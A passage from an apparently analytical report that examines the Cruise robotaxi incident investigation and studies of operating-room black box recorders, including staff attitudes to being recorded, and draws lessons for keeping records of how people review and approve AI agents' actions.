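At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, which was majority-owned by General Motors (GM). The car braked, hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise later told federal regulators that its software had misclassified the impact as a side collision. After a side collision, the car would try to leave the traffic lane, but in this case it should have stayed where it was.

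On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that at a meeting the morning after the accident, Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging. Cruise said in a statement that it then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators and the media, and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. The lawyers took the basic facts of the accident from Exponent's analysis, the police report and company documents, and focused on what employees had known and said.

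Quinn Emanuel's report became public in January 2024, when Cruise (2024) filed it with the California Public Utilities Commission, although every page is marked as attorney-client privileged. The law firm collected more than 205,000 documents, including emails, texts and Slack messages, and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. When their memories conflicted, it gave the most weight to documents written at the time.

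Many of Cruise's employees worked remotely, so much of the response took place in writing or on video calls. More than 200 people joined, at some point, a Slack channel and video meeting that the company called the war room. At first they had only a 14-second video, which showed the Nissan hitting the pedestrian but ended before the dragging. Media reports were blaming Cruise for the whole accident, and senior staff concentrated on correcting them.

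At 3:45 a.m. the director of systems integrity posted that the car seemed to have moved again after the impact, with the pedestrian underneath. He had worked this out from a computerised reconstruction that the car sends to Cruise's remote assistance centre after a collision. Seventy-seven employees were in the channel at the time. The crisis management team discussed the dragging at a 6:00 a.m. meeting, and senior leaders discussed it at 6:45.

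The vehicle's data would have given a misleading impression of when Cruise knew about the dragging. The best evidence, the full 45-second video from nine cameras, was ready on Cruise's computers at 2:14 a.m. But the company's software notified employees only after all of the car's other data had uploaded, and nobody posted the video in the war room until 6:28. Apparently nobody watched it during those four hours.

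The messages alone would have been misleading too. At 12:16 a.m. the communications team drafted a line for reporters saying the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the pedestrian. The vehicle's data shows this was false, and the messages show the drafters did not yet know that. Staff were still giving reporters the line that afternoon, hours after senior members of the communications team had learned of the dragging. The lawyers put both kinds of evidence on one timeline, which let them tell an honest mistake from a statement that senior staff had reason to correct.

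### What Cruise told regulators

Before a 10:30 a.m. meeting with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, Cruise employees prepared for questions about why the car had moved. One employee's notes record a company lawyer's view that this was the "Biggest issue candidly". The employees planned to play the full video and wait for questions.

The internet connection kept failing during the NHTSA meeting, and on one attempt the presenter paused the video after the impact and never restarted it. He had connection trouble again an hour later in the meeting with the DMV. No one from Cruise mentioned the dragging at either meeting. City transport, police and fire officials saw the video without interruption that afternoon, noticed the movement and asked about it.

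Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees had been told of the dragging before these meetings, and that Cruise should have raised it without being asked. The law firm blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that employees had set out to mislead anyone. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that same afternoon, which suggests it was not trying to hide the dragging.

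Cruise's written reports are harder to excuse. NHTSA requires companies to describe what happened before, during and after a crash, and Cruise left the dragging out of both its one-day and ten-day reports. A paralegal had most of the responsibility for them. Before filing the ten-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues on Slack whether there were any updates on the incident and, in particular, on the pedestrian's condition. One replied, "Unfortunately no," and later told interviewers that he had been answering only the question about her condition. The paralegal took it as an answer to both and reported to NHTSA that there was nothing new. Someone reading only the messages could easily have concluded that the colleague was concealing what the company knew.

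Cruise finally included the dragging in its 30-day report, after GM urged it to. In a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The admission makes the law firm's charitable reading less convincing, at least for the written reports.

NHTSA amended its crash-reporting order in June 2025 to give companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. More time would probably not have helped in Cruise's case, since the company repeated the omission after ten days. Some countries now require automated vehicles to log who was in control, but such a log would not record what a company's employees knew.

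### What the messages could not settle

Quinn Emanuel had 205,000 documents but could not establish for certain which video the DMV had seen, which a recording of the meeting would have shown. The DMV said the footage stopped before the car moved again. Most of the Cruise employees at the meeting recalled the full video, but one agreed with the DMV, and the agenda linked to a 12-second version that left out the dragging. Cruise's security team examined the presenter's computer and found that he had the full video and had shared his screen for more than 20 minutes, but could not tell what he had played. The law firm concluded that he had probably played or tried to play the full video, and that connection problems may well have prevented the DMV from seeing the end.

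A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had moved, and the pictures were in Cruise's incident database by 2:23 a.m. From 5:11 a.m., more than 100 employees opened the database, but its logs did not show who had looked at the photographs.

A Cruise employee said he had offered to show the full video to an analyst at the Public Utilities Commission on 3 October. The analyst denied this in a sworn statement. Internal messages from later that month, written before the dispute began, mention the offer, which supports the employee's account but does not prove it.

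Evidence about intention was weaker still. Some employees recalled hearing that a colleague who had attended the DMV meeting was relieved that officials had missed the dragging. One remembered the phrase "we dodged a bullet". Quinn Emanuel reasoned that relief after the meeting did not prove a plan to deceive beforehand. That is correct, but a person who felt relieved had understood that the officials did not know about the dragging, and the natural next step would have been to tell them.

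Some witnesses were no longer available. Cruise cut 24% of its workforce in December 2023, during the investigation, and some of the people who had been at the scene then declined to talk or did not reply. Two members of the remote assistance team were also unavailable. According to notes from an earlier internal interview, one of them had said, "You could see and hear the bumps."

The law firm did not interview any regulators, so its account of the meetings rests mainly on one side's memories and notes. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover GM's. Readers therefore learn that GM pressed for a fuller report to NHTSA, but not what GM's executives knew or when. Still, the firm was not simply protecting Cruise's managers, since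 the chief executive had resigned and Cruise had dismissed nine executives by the time the report came out, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

### A camera and a chat archive

Uber's camera ran continuously, and investigators could match its footage to the vehicle's log almost to the second. The footage showed what the operator did but not why. Cruise's messages include employees' reasons because the employees were trying to persuade one another. In one exchange, the head of government affairs argued for showing regulators a short clip that made the Nissan's fault clear, and two colleagues pushed for the longest video then available. The NTSB had no comparable record of how Uber decided to remove the second operator.

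Nobody at Cruise had designed those messages as a safety record, so they contain little of what people said aloud. The lawyers had to reconstruct the 6:45 a.m. leadership meeting from participants' memories and from messages that referred to it. Their investigation took three months.

In both cases, outsiders depended on the evidence the company chose to hand over. Uber supplied its data to a federal safety agency. Cruise gave its own lawyers unlimited access, but regulators had more trouble getting evidence. On 10 October the DMV asked for footage from all nine cameras, starting a minute before the impact. Three days later, Cruise showed the DMV a longer video from only six cameras, without the low frontal views that showed the dragging most clearly. Officials objected, and Cruise uploaded the original 45-second video that day.

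Teams that run AI agents work more like Cruise's employees than like the operator in Tempe. They often work remotely, talk through chat and video calls, and receive the machine's data in pieces. The Cruise investigation suggests that outsiders could learn a lot from any messages OpenAI's responders exchanged in June and July 2026, if they also interviewed the people who wrote them. But the messages in Cruise's filing are mostly about what the company said after its accident. The law firm's remit excluded the cars' safety, so its report does not cover how engineers had decided that a car should pull over after a collision without first checking that nobody was underneath.

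## How an operating-room recorder works and what it finds

Some hospitals have installed operating-room recorders to make a joint record of their people and machines, which neither Uber nor Cruise had set out to do. The best-known product is the OR Black Box, which the surgeon Teodor Grantcharov invented and first installed at a Toronto hospital. Peregrin (2023), in *Black Box Technology Shines Light on Improving OR Safety, Efficiency*, counted 24 hospitals using it in the United States, Canada and western Europe.

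Much of the research comes from people connected to the product. All 17 studies that Siegel and colleagues reviewed used the OR Black Box, and Grantcharov co-authored 13 of them.

### One operation in Amsterdam

Between February 2017 and January 2018, a university hospital in Amsterdam recorded 35 keyhole operations on the abdomen and showed the surgical teams a short film of their own work. *Implementing structured team debriefing using a Black Box in the operating room* (van Dalen, Jansen and colleagues, 2020) describes the process in enough detail to follow one operation through it.

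The hospital's directors and its staff council had approved the trial, staff had agreed in writing to take part, and the patient had been free to refuse. The recorder used ordinary surveillance cameras already in the ceiling and microphones hung from the monitors. It also captured video from the laparoscope (the camera inside the patient's abdomen) and the patient's heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen level from the anaesthesia monitor. It synchronised all of these as it captured them, whereas air accident investigators have to line up separate clocks afterwards.

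Recording started around the time-out, the surgical safety checklist's last check before the first incision, and stopped at the sign-out, the check before the patient leaves the room. Sheets covered the patient by the time-out, which protected the patient's privacy. But the recording missed the start of anaesthesia and the removal of the breathing tube, which are probably the riskiest moments of an anaesthetist's work.

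A unit in the hospital stripped personal identifiers from the data and encrypted it. After the sign-out, a researcher sent the file over a secure connection to the recorder's analysis centre in Toronto. There, software flagged possible near misses. Surgeons and human-factors specialists, who study how people work with equipment and with one another, reviewed the whole recording for false alarms, events the software had missed and misplaced flags. They also rated the operating team on published scales for skills such as communication. The surgeons in Amsterdam had briefed the analysts on local procedures, since someone in another country could easily mistake a local habit for an error.

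The resulting report was too long and detailed for a team meeting, so the analysts reduced it to a clip of about 10 minutes. The clip showed two views of the room, the laparoscope's picture and the anaesthesia monitor. A timeline underneath marked good moments in green and bad ones in red, with written comments. The faces were blurred and the voices altered. The report was back in Amsterdam within 48 hours.

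A professor of psychiatry who was not part of the surgical team led the debriefing, using a six-step model developed by van Dalen, van Haperen and colleagues in *Development of a Model for Video-Assisted Postoperative Team Debriefing*. The discussion covered the working environment, the organisation, and the team's awareness of what was going on, communication and teamwork.

Staff spoke largely English during the operation and Dutch in the debriefing. Neither the software nor the analysts in Toronto could handle Dutch, so the researchers asked staff to speak English while the recorder was running and to switch back if they needed to. The researchers expected little trouble, because educated Dutch people generally speak English well. Staff, especially the nurses, later said that speaking English had got in the way of their normal work.

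This is a serious flaw in a study of communication. A nurse with a vague worry would have had to express it in a second language, in front of a microphone, and might have said nothing. The researchers note that the recordings contained idle chat and loud music, which suggests that people were fairly relaxed. But several staff said that the recorder had made them more aware of how they communicated. Speech on a recording like this is better evidence of what the team said that day than of what it would have said unrecorded. In a study now under way in Copenhagen, Amsterdam and Hamburg, staff speak their own language, according to TrialX's *Operating Room Black Box Supported Debriefings*.

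### What the Amsterdam staff thought of it

The trial measured staff satisfaction but did not test whether operations became safer. The 81 participants filled in 151 questionnaires after their debriefings, and in 148 of them (98%) they said they would recommend the debriefing to colleagues. On average, they rated the report and clip 8.2 out of 10 as a debriefing tool.

That 98% is a share of questionnaires, and some people filled in many, so one enthusiastic surgeon could be counted several times. Lead surgeons returned 33 questionnaires, 14 of them from someone who had already attended more than ten debriefings. All participants had volunteered, and one of the six surgeons also led the project. Lead surgeons were more satisfied than their colleagues, which may be because surgeons had started the project.

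The three people who would not recommend the exercise gave more specific reasons. Two were anaesthetists. The recording had left out the start and end of their work, and the software could not yet assess the rest in as much detail as it did for surgeons and nurses. The third was a trainee surgeon whose supervisor had cancelled at the last minute, after an operation in which little had happened. Recording only part of a team's work evidently makes the exercise less useful to the people who do the rest.

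Gathering the team for a debriefing was harder than making the film. On average, four of the seven or eight members attended, and the researchers postponed sessions when fewer than four could come. The report took two days to produce, but debriefings took place a median of 14 working days after the operation. Staff said the footage helped them recall the operation well enough, and those who waited longer were no less satisfied. Their satisfaction doesn't establish that they learned as much as they would have from an earlier debriefing.

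The new three-city study aims to hold debriefings about five days after surgery, and at most 21. Team members now nominate moments for discussion in a short questionnaire, which they fill in within 12 hours of the operation, and researchers cut two to four clips around those moments. This should make the sessions more relevant to participants. But a team can only nominate moments it noticed, and the Amsterdam researchers had wanted a recorder partly because teams often miss their own errors.

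### What counts as an event

The analysts had far more material than a 10-minute clip could hold. *Analyzing and Discussing Human Factors Affecting Surgical Patient Safety Using Innovative Technology* (van Dalen, Jung and colleagues, 2022) reports an average of 52.5 relevant events per operation, good and bad combined, for the 35 Amsterdam operations. *System Factors Affecting Patient Safety in the OR* (2021) covers 24 keyhole operations at a single Dutch hospital between May and November 2017, probably from the same trial. Its analysts found about half as many events, with a median of 14 safety threats and 12 "resilience supports" (things that helped the team cope) per operation.

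Reviewers of the same recording still have to decide which events to count. During the recorder's first year in Toronto, analysts found a median of 20 errors per operation in 132 patients, according to Peregrin. The most common errors were using too little force and misjudging the distance to the tissue, so the total is less alarming than it sounds. The analysts also counted 138 audible distractions per operation and found that a door opened about once every two minutes. A hospital can use figures like these to track its own progress if its definitions stay the same, but they are a poor basis for comparing hospitals.

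The two Dutch analyses agree that most of the events, good and bad, involved people and how they worked together, and that few came from the equipment. Communication failures were the main topic of the Amsterdam debriefings. One anaesthetist learned from a session to be more specific when asking the surgeon for something, a lesson that would probably not appear in a patient's notes.

Recordings also preserve things that went well. In U of T Magazine's *What Really Makes Surgery Safer*, Patricia Trbovich, who studies these recordings, gives examples such as a nurse who gets an extra instrument ready before anyone asks. Such actions rarely appear in incident reports because no incident follows. At Duke University, surgeons show colleagues a recorded cancer operation in which a large vein was damaged. The anaesthesia team saw the bleeding and called for blood and extra help, and within minutes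 the surgeons had opened the abdomen and repaired the vein. The patient's notes would normally mention the bleeding and the repair, but probably not how the team managed it so quickly.

### A checklist on video and on paper

*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared video of 45 gynaecological operations with the safety checklist entries in the patients' electronic records. The operations were recorded in one operating room in Copenhagen between August and October 2021. The video showed that teams completed 47% of checklist items, while the electronic records listed 89% as completed.

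The checklist had 28 items in three stages, which were a sign-in before anaesthesia, the time-out and the sign-out. It appeared only on a computer screen, where one nurse ticked the items for everyone. When the researchers reviewed the video, they counted an item as completed only if somebody spoke about it at the right stage, so items checked silently or discussed too early counted as missed.

This rule is strict, but it follows from the checklist's purpose. The World Health Organization introduced the checklist in 2008 partly to make surgical teams talk, so that everyone hears about an allergy or an expected problem before it matters. A silent check may prevent one particular error, but it does not inform the rest of the team. Even so, the 47% does not mean that staff skipped more than half of the checks. Mismatches could have quite different reasons, as the individual items show.

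| Checklist item | Completed on video | Ticked in the record | What lay behind the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity, at sign-in | 45 of 45 | 39 of 45 | Staff did it but did not always tick it |
| Pulse oximeter (blood-oxygen sensor) working | 1 of 45 | 36 of 45 | Staff checked it without saying so |
| Patient correctly positioned | 0 of 45 | 43 of 45 | Staff who mentioned it did so too early, usually before anaesthesia |
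| Team members introduced | 3 of 45 | 43 of 45 | No explanation given |
| Needles, instruments and sponges counted | 15 of 36 sign-outs | 42 of 42 sign-outs | Staff counted aloud every time, but usually too early |

The video score understates the team's actual care on the oximeter and the count. As with the oximeter, staff checked the anaesthesia machine but almost never announced it. A rough calculation from the study's figures suggests that crediting all three items in every operation would raise the video score by about ten percentage points, still leaving a gap of around 30 points. Some of that gap may also be silent checking, since nobody ever announced that the surgical field was sterile, though presumably somebody had made sure of it.

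The introductions are harder to explain away, because they have to be spoken aloud. Perhaps colleagues who had worked together for years felt that the item didn't apply to them and ticked it anyway, but the tick would still be false. The record was also wrong about entire stages. Nine teams skipped the sign-out, but the record lacked one for only three operations, so at least six recorded sign-outs had not taken place.

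In 31 of the 45 operations, the nurse ticked nearly the whole sign-in list, and 12 of its 15 items had a tick every time. In the other 14, the nurse left most of the anaesthesia items blank. Møller and colleagues do not test why, but some nurses may have ticked the list as a block while others ticked only what they had seen or heard themselves. If so, the nurses who left items blank kept the more honest records, although an auditor would have marked them down.

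The study has weaknesses. It covered a single operating room, and staff sometimes went through sign-in items before the patient came in, when the researchers' scoring would not have counted them. Grantcharov was a co-author, and the researchers watched the videos at his company's offices. Three researchers scored the first five operations separately and then compared answers, but one person scored the last ten alone.

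A second study, which Grantcharov did not co-author, makes the result more convincing. *Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR* (Rennie, Soenens and colleagues, 2026) covered only the time-out, in 212 blood-vessel procedures at a different hospital. Staff reported completing 95.5% of the items, but video showed they completed 46.8%. The Copenhagen figures for the time-out alone were 95% and 47%. The two teams used different scoring tools, so such a close match is partly luck. The second study also found that more experienced surgeons were less likely to start the time-out, and less thorough when they did.

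### Needles in Toronto and at Stanford

Surgeons often begin a keyhole operation by pushing a hollow Veress needle through the wall of the abdomen to inflate the abdomen with gas. They cannot see where the tip is going, and it sometimes hits an organ. In *Underreporting of Veress Needle Injuries*, Jung, Adams-McGavin and Grantcharov (2019) searched for such injuries in 131 operations in Toronto, once by having surgeons watch the recordings and once by having assessors read the patients' charts.

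The recordings showed 12 injuries and the charts mentioned three. The recordings also showed 47 near misses, and the charts none.

Some of this gap exists because surgeons write charts to help other doctors look after the patient, and a needle that almost hit something doesn't affect that care. The missing injuries are more troubling. Both methods picked up injuries to the liver and stomach, but the charts left out every injury to the omentum, a fatty sheet that hangs in front of the bowel, even when the surgeon had to repair it. Seven of the 12 injuries needed some repair, which in one case took up 12% of the operating time. Since the charts included only three injuries, at least four of those repairs went unrecorded. The surgeons may have thought them too minor to write down. But a hospital that relied on its charts would have believed that this needle injured about one patient in 44, when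 the true figure was about one in 11.

*Why every operating room needs a black box*, a 2023 opinion article on the website of the Association of American Medical Colleges, describes an operation at Stanford Hospital that ended with a surgical needle apparently missing. The nurses' list of opened packages included one more needle than anyone could find. The team searched the table, the drapes and the floor, and X-rayed the patient before closing the incisions, but found no needle. The recording later showed that somebody had opened a package of needles during a shift change and that nurses from both shifts had added it to the list, so no needle was actually missing.

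Interviews might never have settled this, because each nurse could have truthfully said that they had seen the package and recorded it correctly. The mistake was in the handover between them, and neither could have seen it from where they stood. Afterwards the hospital clarified who records additions to the count and reviewed its policies on objects left inside patients.

Stanford has extended its recorders to 14 operating rooms and holds regular meetings where staff watch selected moments together. Forrester, Gostic and colleagues (2026), in *Tips for Success*, report that the clips last 20 to 40 seconds, but that preparing one meeting takes the organisers 10 to 15 hours in total. The first meeting, in September 2023, dealt with objects left inside patients, and led the hospital to put its procedure for a missing item one click away in the electronic record. Staff have to request a recording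 within 30 days, after which the hospital erases it.

Even a full recording can fail to show why an incident happened. The same Stanford article describes a patient whose heart stopped while the team was inflating her abdomen with gas. More than 20 people helped save her. The recorder captured video, sound and her vital signs, and the hospital could work out who had called for help, when it arrived and how long it took to stabilise her. But the reasons for her collapse "remain unclear", according to the article.

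### What carries over to AI operations

The Copenhagen result applies fairly directly to anyone who approves an AI agent's actions by clicking a button or ticking a box. A tick is weak evidence of review, and even weaker when one person ticks on behalf of others, as the nurses did. If an approval form has a box for an engineer to confirm that backups exist, an investigator should expect the box to be ticked whether or not anyone verified this.

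Unlike the Danish medical record, which did not store when staff performed each check, approval software can easily log when a request appeared and when somebody approved it. If an engineer approves three pages of proposed changes four seconds after they appear, the engineer can't have read them. A long delay proves much less, because the engineer may have been doing something else.

The rule that a check must be spoken aloud suits a surgical team, whose members need to hear one another. It transfers less well to an engineer on call at night, who usually works alone and reads in silence. A microphone would pick up nothing from even a careful review. For such work, the deliberation record would have to come from what people write, or from calls like the one in the example of the deleted order records.

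Surgery is also unusually easy to record. The team shares one room, and the operation has an obvious beginning and end, so a few cameras and microphones can capture nearly everyone who matters. Even so, the Amsterdam recorder started too late and stopped too early for the anaesthetists. At OpenAI, separate groups of people made the relevant observations in late May, late June and early July 2026. Nobody knew at the time that these observations belonged to one incident, so nobody could have known when to start recording.

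Such an incident would also be too long for anyone to review in full. The analysts in Toronto could watch each operation from start to finish and so catch what their software had missed, but investigators here would face two months of meetings, calls and chat from several teams. They would have to rely on software to select what they review, and its omissions would be much harder to spot.

The surgical approach should work best for the parts of AI operations that most resemble surgery, which are short, frequent and similar each time. Examples are approving a deletion and handing over to the next shift. At a handover, two engineers who each log the same alert could make one incident look like two, much as two nurses at Stanford made it look as if a needle was missing.

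## Why operating-room staff resist being recorded

MIT Technology Review's June 2024 newsletter *What using artificial intelligence to help monitor surgery can teach us* reports that staff at one hospital with operating-room recorders turned the cameras round or unplugged them. It also reports that many doctors and nurses boycotted the system, and that some refused to work in the rooms that had it. Surgeons at the hospital with the sabotaged cameras took up to six months to get used to them, according to the newsletter.

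The newsletter doesn't name the hospital or count the refusals, so it doesn't show how common such behaviour is. Almost 40 institutions had recorders by then, so resistance evidently doesn't always stop a hospital from installing them. But a recorder captures nothing if staff avoid the room. If they work there but hold back what they would otherwise say, the result may be worse, because investigators get an incomplete record that looks complete.

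### What French staff and patients expected

In *Implementation of audiovisual recording in the operating room*, Slosse, Allemang--Trivalle and colleagues (2026) surveyed 321 surgical staff (surgeons and scrub nurses), 378 anaesthesia staff (anaesthetists and nurse anaesthetists) and 132 patients in France between April 2023 and July 2024. Of the surgical staff, 53.6% said they were mistrustful of working in a room with a recorder, as did 62.7% of the anaesthesia staff. Almost a third of the anaesthesia staff were "very mistrustful", compared with 19% of the surgical staff. Fewer than a quarter of either group were at all enthusiastic.

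The questionnaire also listed possible harms, and large majorities expected every one of them.

| Harm that staff expected | Surgical staff | Anaesthesia staff |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion of patients' privacy | 81.6% | 83.6% |
| Surveillance and control by superiors | 81.3% | 83.3% |
| More stress for staff and patients | 78.5% | 81.5% |
| Legal use of recordings against staff | 78.2% | 76.2% |
| Breach of professional secrecy | 77.3% | 78.3% |
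| Loss of autonomy | 71.3% | 73.3% |
| Damage to relations between colleagues | 69.8% | 68.3% |

These figures are too close for the ranking to mean much. People who disliked the idea may have agreed with any harm the questionnaire listed. Staff could also expect harm without opposing the recorder. Among surgical staff, 78.2% feared legal use and only 53.6% were mistrustful, so at least roughly a quarter feared legal use without being mistrustful.

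Most staff expected recording to improve education and training (86.9% of surgical staff and 75.4% of anaesthesia staff), and about 85% of each group thought a recorder would help with distractions. Nurses were keener than doctors, with 82% of scrub nurses expecting a recorder to improve professional practice, against 65.6% of surgeons. But scrub nurses were also more worried than surgeons about patients' privacy, so a hospital that had reassured its surgeons might still meet resistance from its nurses.

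The survey is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Only 36.3% of the anaesthesia staff and 21.7% of the surgical staff who opened the questionnaire completed it, and those with strong opinions were probably more likely to finish. Only 77 of the 699 respondents had personal experience of a recorder, so the rest were predicting how they would feel about one. The share with experience ranged from 5.6% of nurse anaesthetists to 17.4% of scrub nurses.

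By contrast, 84.8% of patients favoured recorders. Their most common reason was that recording would make professionals more accountable, which 77.3% expected. Among patients who had suffered complications, 70.2% supported using recordings as legal evidence, compared with 47.1% of the others. Many patients therefore supported the legal use that most staff feared. However, two-thirds of patients worried about their own privacy.

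These patients were not typical. Slosse and colleagues recruited them through patient associations, more than a third had suffered complications, and five in six were over 50. Still, a smaller American study had similar results. *Patient Perceptions of Audio and Video Recording in the Operating Room* (2022) reports interviews with 49 people awaiting surgery in 2018. Patients wanted access to recordings of their own operations, partly to use as evidence in a dispute. Some hoped a recorder would discourage bad behaviour, while others worried that it would make the surgical team anxious.

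### Surveys in Texas, Denmark and Canada

Staff name different worries when asked open questions than when given a list. Campbell, Gardner and colleagues (2023), in *Interprofessional staff perspectives on the adoption of OR black box technology*, put open questions to staff at a Dallas teaching hospital that had recently installed recorders in five of its 59 operating rooms. Of 157 people invited, 47 replied. Their most common concern, with 21 mentions, was psychological safety, the confidence that one can admit a mistake or question a colleague without suffering for it. They mentioned privacy 16 times, loss of trust nine times, and legal trouble only four times, with all four mentions coming from doctors.

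That is far fewer than the three-quarters of French staff who feared legal use. The most likely explanation is the form of the question. Most people will agree when asked that a recording could end up in court, but far fewer seem to think of it unprompted. The countries also differ, and some Dallas respondents who mentioned punishment may have been thinking of lawsuits. But one called the recorder "a punitive measure that discourages open communication", which is a complaint more about managers and colleagues than about lawyers.

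It is unclear how many of the 47 respondents had worked with a recorder. Campbell and colleagues write that 37 had, but their table shows 37 who had not. The text is more plausible, because the hospital had selected the 157 staff because they worked mainly in rooms with recorders. If the text is right, the Dallas complaints deserve more weight than the French ones, despite the small sample.

Operating-room staff in Copenhagen seemed much less worried than those in Toronto. *Healthcare professionals’ perception of safety culture and the Operating Room* (Strandbygaard, Dose and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of the Copenhagen staff in 2019, before their hospital introduced a recorder. Of the 145 people invited, 100 gave complete answers, and none had ever worked with a recorder. Thirteen percent were concerned about sharing digital information, compared with 45% in a parallel survey in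 Toronto. The researchers suggest that Canadians worry more because medical lawsuits are more common in North America than in Scandinavia.

The contrast is real but less certain than it looks. The 13% leaves out another 5% who said they were extremely concerned, so the Danish figure should be 18%. The Toronto survey had only 43 respondents. The questions also measured general unease about how organisations and governments use personal data, and a Danish nurse could be comfortable with that but still dislike a microphone over the operating table. In the Copenhagen survey's questions about the recorder itself, average opinion was on the favourable side of neutral, but only five people out of 100 were clearly in favour.

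Both surveys also tested whether worry about recording was linked to the impostor phenomenon, in which successful people privately doubt their competence and expect others to expose them as frauds. In Copenhagen, 71% of staff reported moderate or frequent feelings of this kind, as did 72% in Toronto. The Toronto staff with stronger impostor feelings worried more about lawsuits, but the correlation was weak (0.32) and accounted for about a tenth of the variation in that worry. In Copenhagen, impostor scores were unrelated to views of the recorder. On this evidence, a hospital would be unwise to treat objections to recording as a symptom of insecurity.

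In *Operating Room Black Box (ORBB)*, Nippak, Ross and colleagues (2025) surveyed the 50 nurses on one unit of a teaching hospital in Ontario, 88% of whom had no experience of a recorder. Of the nurses, 58% agreed that a recorder could improve the safety culture, and 28% disagreed. On whether it would improve communication within the team, 40% agreed and 42% disagreed. Every nurse on the unit completed the questionnaire, which is unusual. A nurse whose job was to promote the project handed it out at staff meetings, and some nurses may have answered more favourably than they would have in private.

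Nine of the nurses added written comments. One wrote that the recorder could be "seen as a way to punish team members", and another worried about litigation. A third expected that nurses would become "anxious and distracted about potential repercussions" and that patients would be worse off as a result. Others thought the recorder could make care safer and more consistent.

### Which fears have evidence behind them

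Most of the staff who feared punishment had never worked under a recorder, but their fear was reasonable. The software blurs faces and distorts voices, but until a recording is deleted, administrators can see the room number, the time of the operation and the patient's record number, according to MIT Technology Review. Anyone with those details and a staff rota could work out who was in the room. Christopher Mantyh, a senior manager at Duke University Hospital, which has recorders in seven operating rooms, told the magazine that this creates a sense that "Big Brother is watching".

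Employers do sometimes discipline people based on such footage, as Uber did with test-car operators who broke its phone policy. Few people would object, since an operator looking at a phone endangered everyone on the road. But cases like this make it hard to promise honestly that no one will ever be punished. Staff who hear that promise will wonder what would happen if the camera recorded something reckless.

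Staff also fear lawsuits, and this fear has some basis, since many patients say they would want the recording as evidence. A court might not let them have it, though, and Constable, Shum and Clark (2024), in *Enhancing surgical performance in cardiothoracic surgery with innovations from computer vision*, consider the legal fears probably unfounded because video usually helps the staff.

Privacy covers at least two worries, which call for different remedies. The French questions were largely about patients, whose bodies and medical details the recorder captures. In Dallas, a respondent objected to constant filming and to the risk that hackers would steal the files, given how often they attack hospitals. Blurring faces gives patients some protection, but it protects surgeons much less, because their colleagues know who was operating at the time, and it does not help staff who dislike being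 watched at work.

For an investigator, the most serious concern is that people will stop speaking freely. The Hawthorne effect is a change in behaviour caused by knowing that one is being observed, and there is some evidence of it in operating rooms. Slosse and colleagues cite a 2018 cohort study by Bergström, Larsson and Stenberg, which found that recording keyhole operations reduced irrelevant conversation between surgeons. The Amsterdam staff who became more conscious of how they communicated are another sign of the effect.

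Less chatter is probably good for the patient, but it is more worrying for a deliberation record because people who start to question whether a remark is relevant may also keep quiet about a vague doubt. None of the surveys measured this. Those who predicted it, such as the Dallas respondent who expected less open communication, may be right, but staff could equally speak up more if they knew a recording would show they had given a warning.

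The evidence on stress is thinner. About four in five French staff expected recorders to increase it, as did some of the Ontario nurses and the American patients. These were all predictions, and the French question combined stress for staff with stress for patients, so the result doesn't show how many professionals were worried about themselves. Surgeons at one hospital took up to six months to get used to the cameras, which suggests that the strain can be real and can fade. Their experience doesn't establish how often it fades, and they may still have minded the cameras after they stopped complaining.

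### What made staff more willing

At the hospital with the sabotaged cameras, managers spoke to staff one at a time and explained how the system disguised people's identities and deleted recordings automatically. MIT Technology Review reports that staff trusted the system more afterwards. The conversations may well have helped, but staff were also getting used to the cameras over the same months, and nobody compared them with colleagues who had received no explanation.

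*Implementation of the Operating Room Black Box Research Program* (Boet, Etherington and colleagues, 2021) describes how Ottawa's largest hospital prepared to install a recorder in one operating room in 2018. The team interviewed 15 patients, 17 clinicians and nine administrators. The patients and administrators were largely positive, though the administrators stressed that nobody should use recordings to punish staff. Clinicians ranged from enthusiastic to threatened, and worried most about confidentiality and legal consequences. Some of their questions were based on misunderstandings, which the team corrected on an internal website.

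The team held 23 formal meetings and other events over 12 months and recruited ten nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists to explain the project to their own professions. A sign on the door showed that the room had a recorder, and the team's briefing before each operation confirmed that it was running. Staff and patients had four chances to opt out, the last up to 48 hours after the operation. For observational studies that collected no identifying details, the hospital treated anyone who didn't opt out as having agreed. Other studies required written consent.

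Boet and colleagues believe these efforts reduced resistance, but they did not measure resistance before and after. One of the paper's authors also invented the recorder. The request to clinicians was fairly modest, too, because the recording was for research, in a single room, and directed by an anaesthetist who worked alongside them. Several said they would take part because they trusted him. The same interviews showed a lack of trust in hospital management. If managers had proposed the recorder to investigate incidents, the same meetings and posters might have achieved much less.

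More than 95% of the French staff called for formal consent from staff and patients, and at least 97% wanted clear rules on who owns the recordings and what they can be used for. Slosse and colleagues interpret this as conditional acceptance, which seems too hopeful, because a person can oppose recorders altogether and still want rules in case they come. Only 53% of surgical staff and 38.4% of anaesthesia staff thought that measures taken in advance could avoid the risks. This result is more telling, since it suggests that most of the anaesthesia staff doubted that any safeguard would be enough.

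Limiting managers' access to recordings should matter, given how many French staff feared surveillance by their superiors, but none of these studies tested whether tighter limits would make staff more willing to be recorded. The Amsterdam trial doesn't settle this either, because the staff council had approved it and every participant had agreed in writing, so the people who might have objected were never recorded. Consent also means little if staff could lose work by refusing. One Ontario nurse expected that anyone who did not agree would be unable to work in the operating room.

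The best-supported advice is rather general. Hospitals that explained the recorder, let people refuse and put a trusted colleague in charge got it running, but no study has separated the effect of these measures from the effect of time.

### Teams that can talk elsewhere

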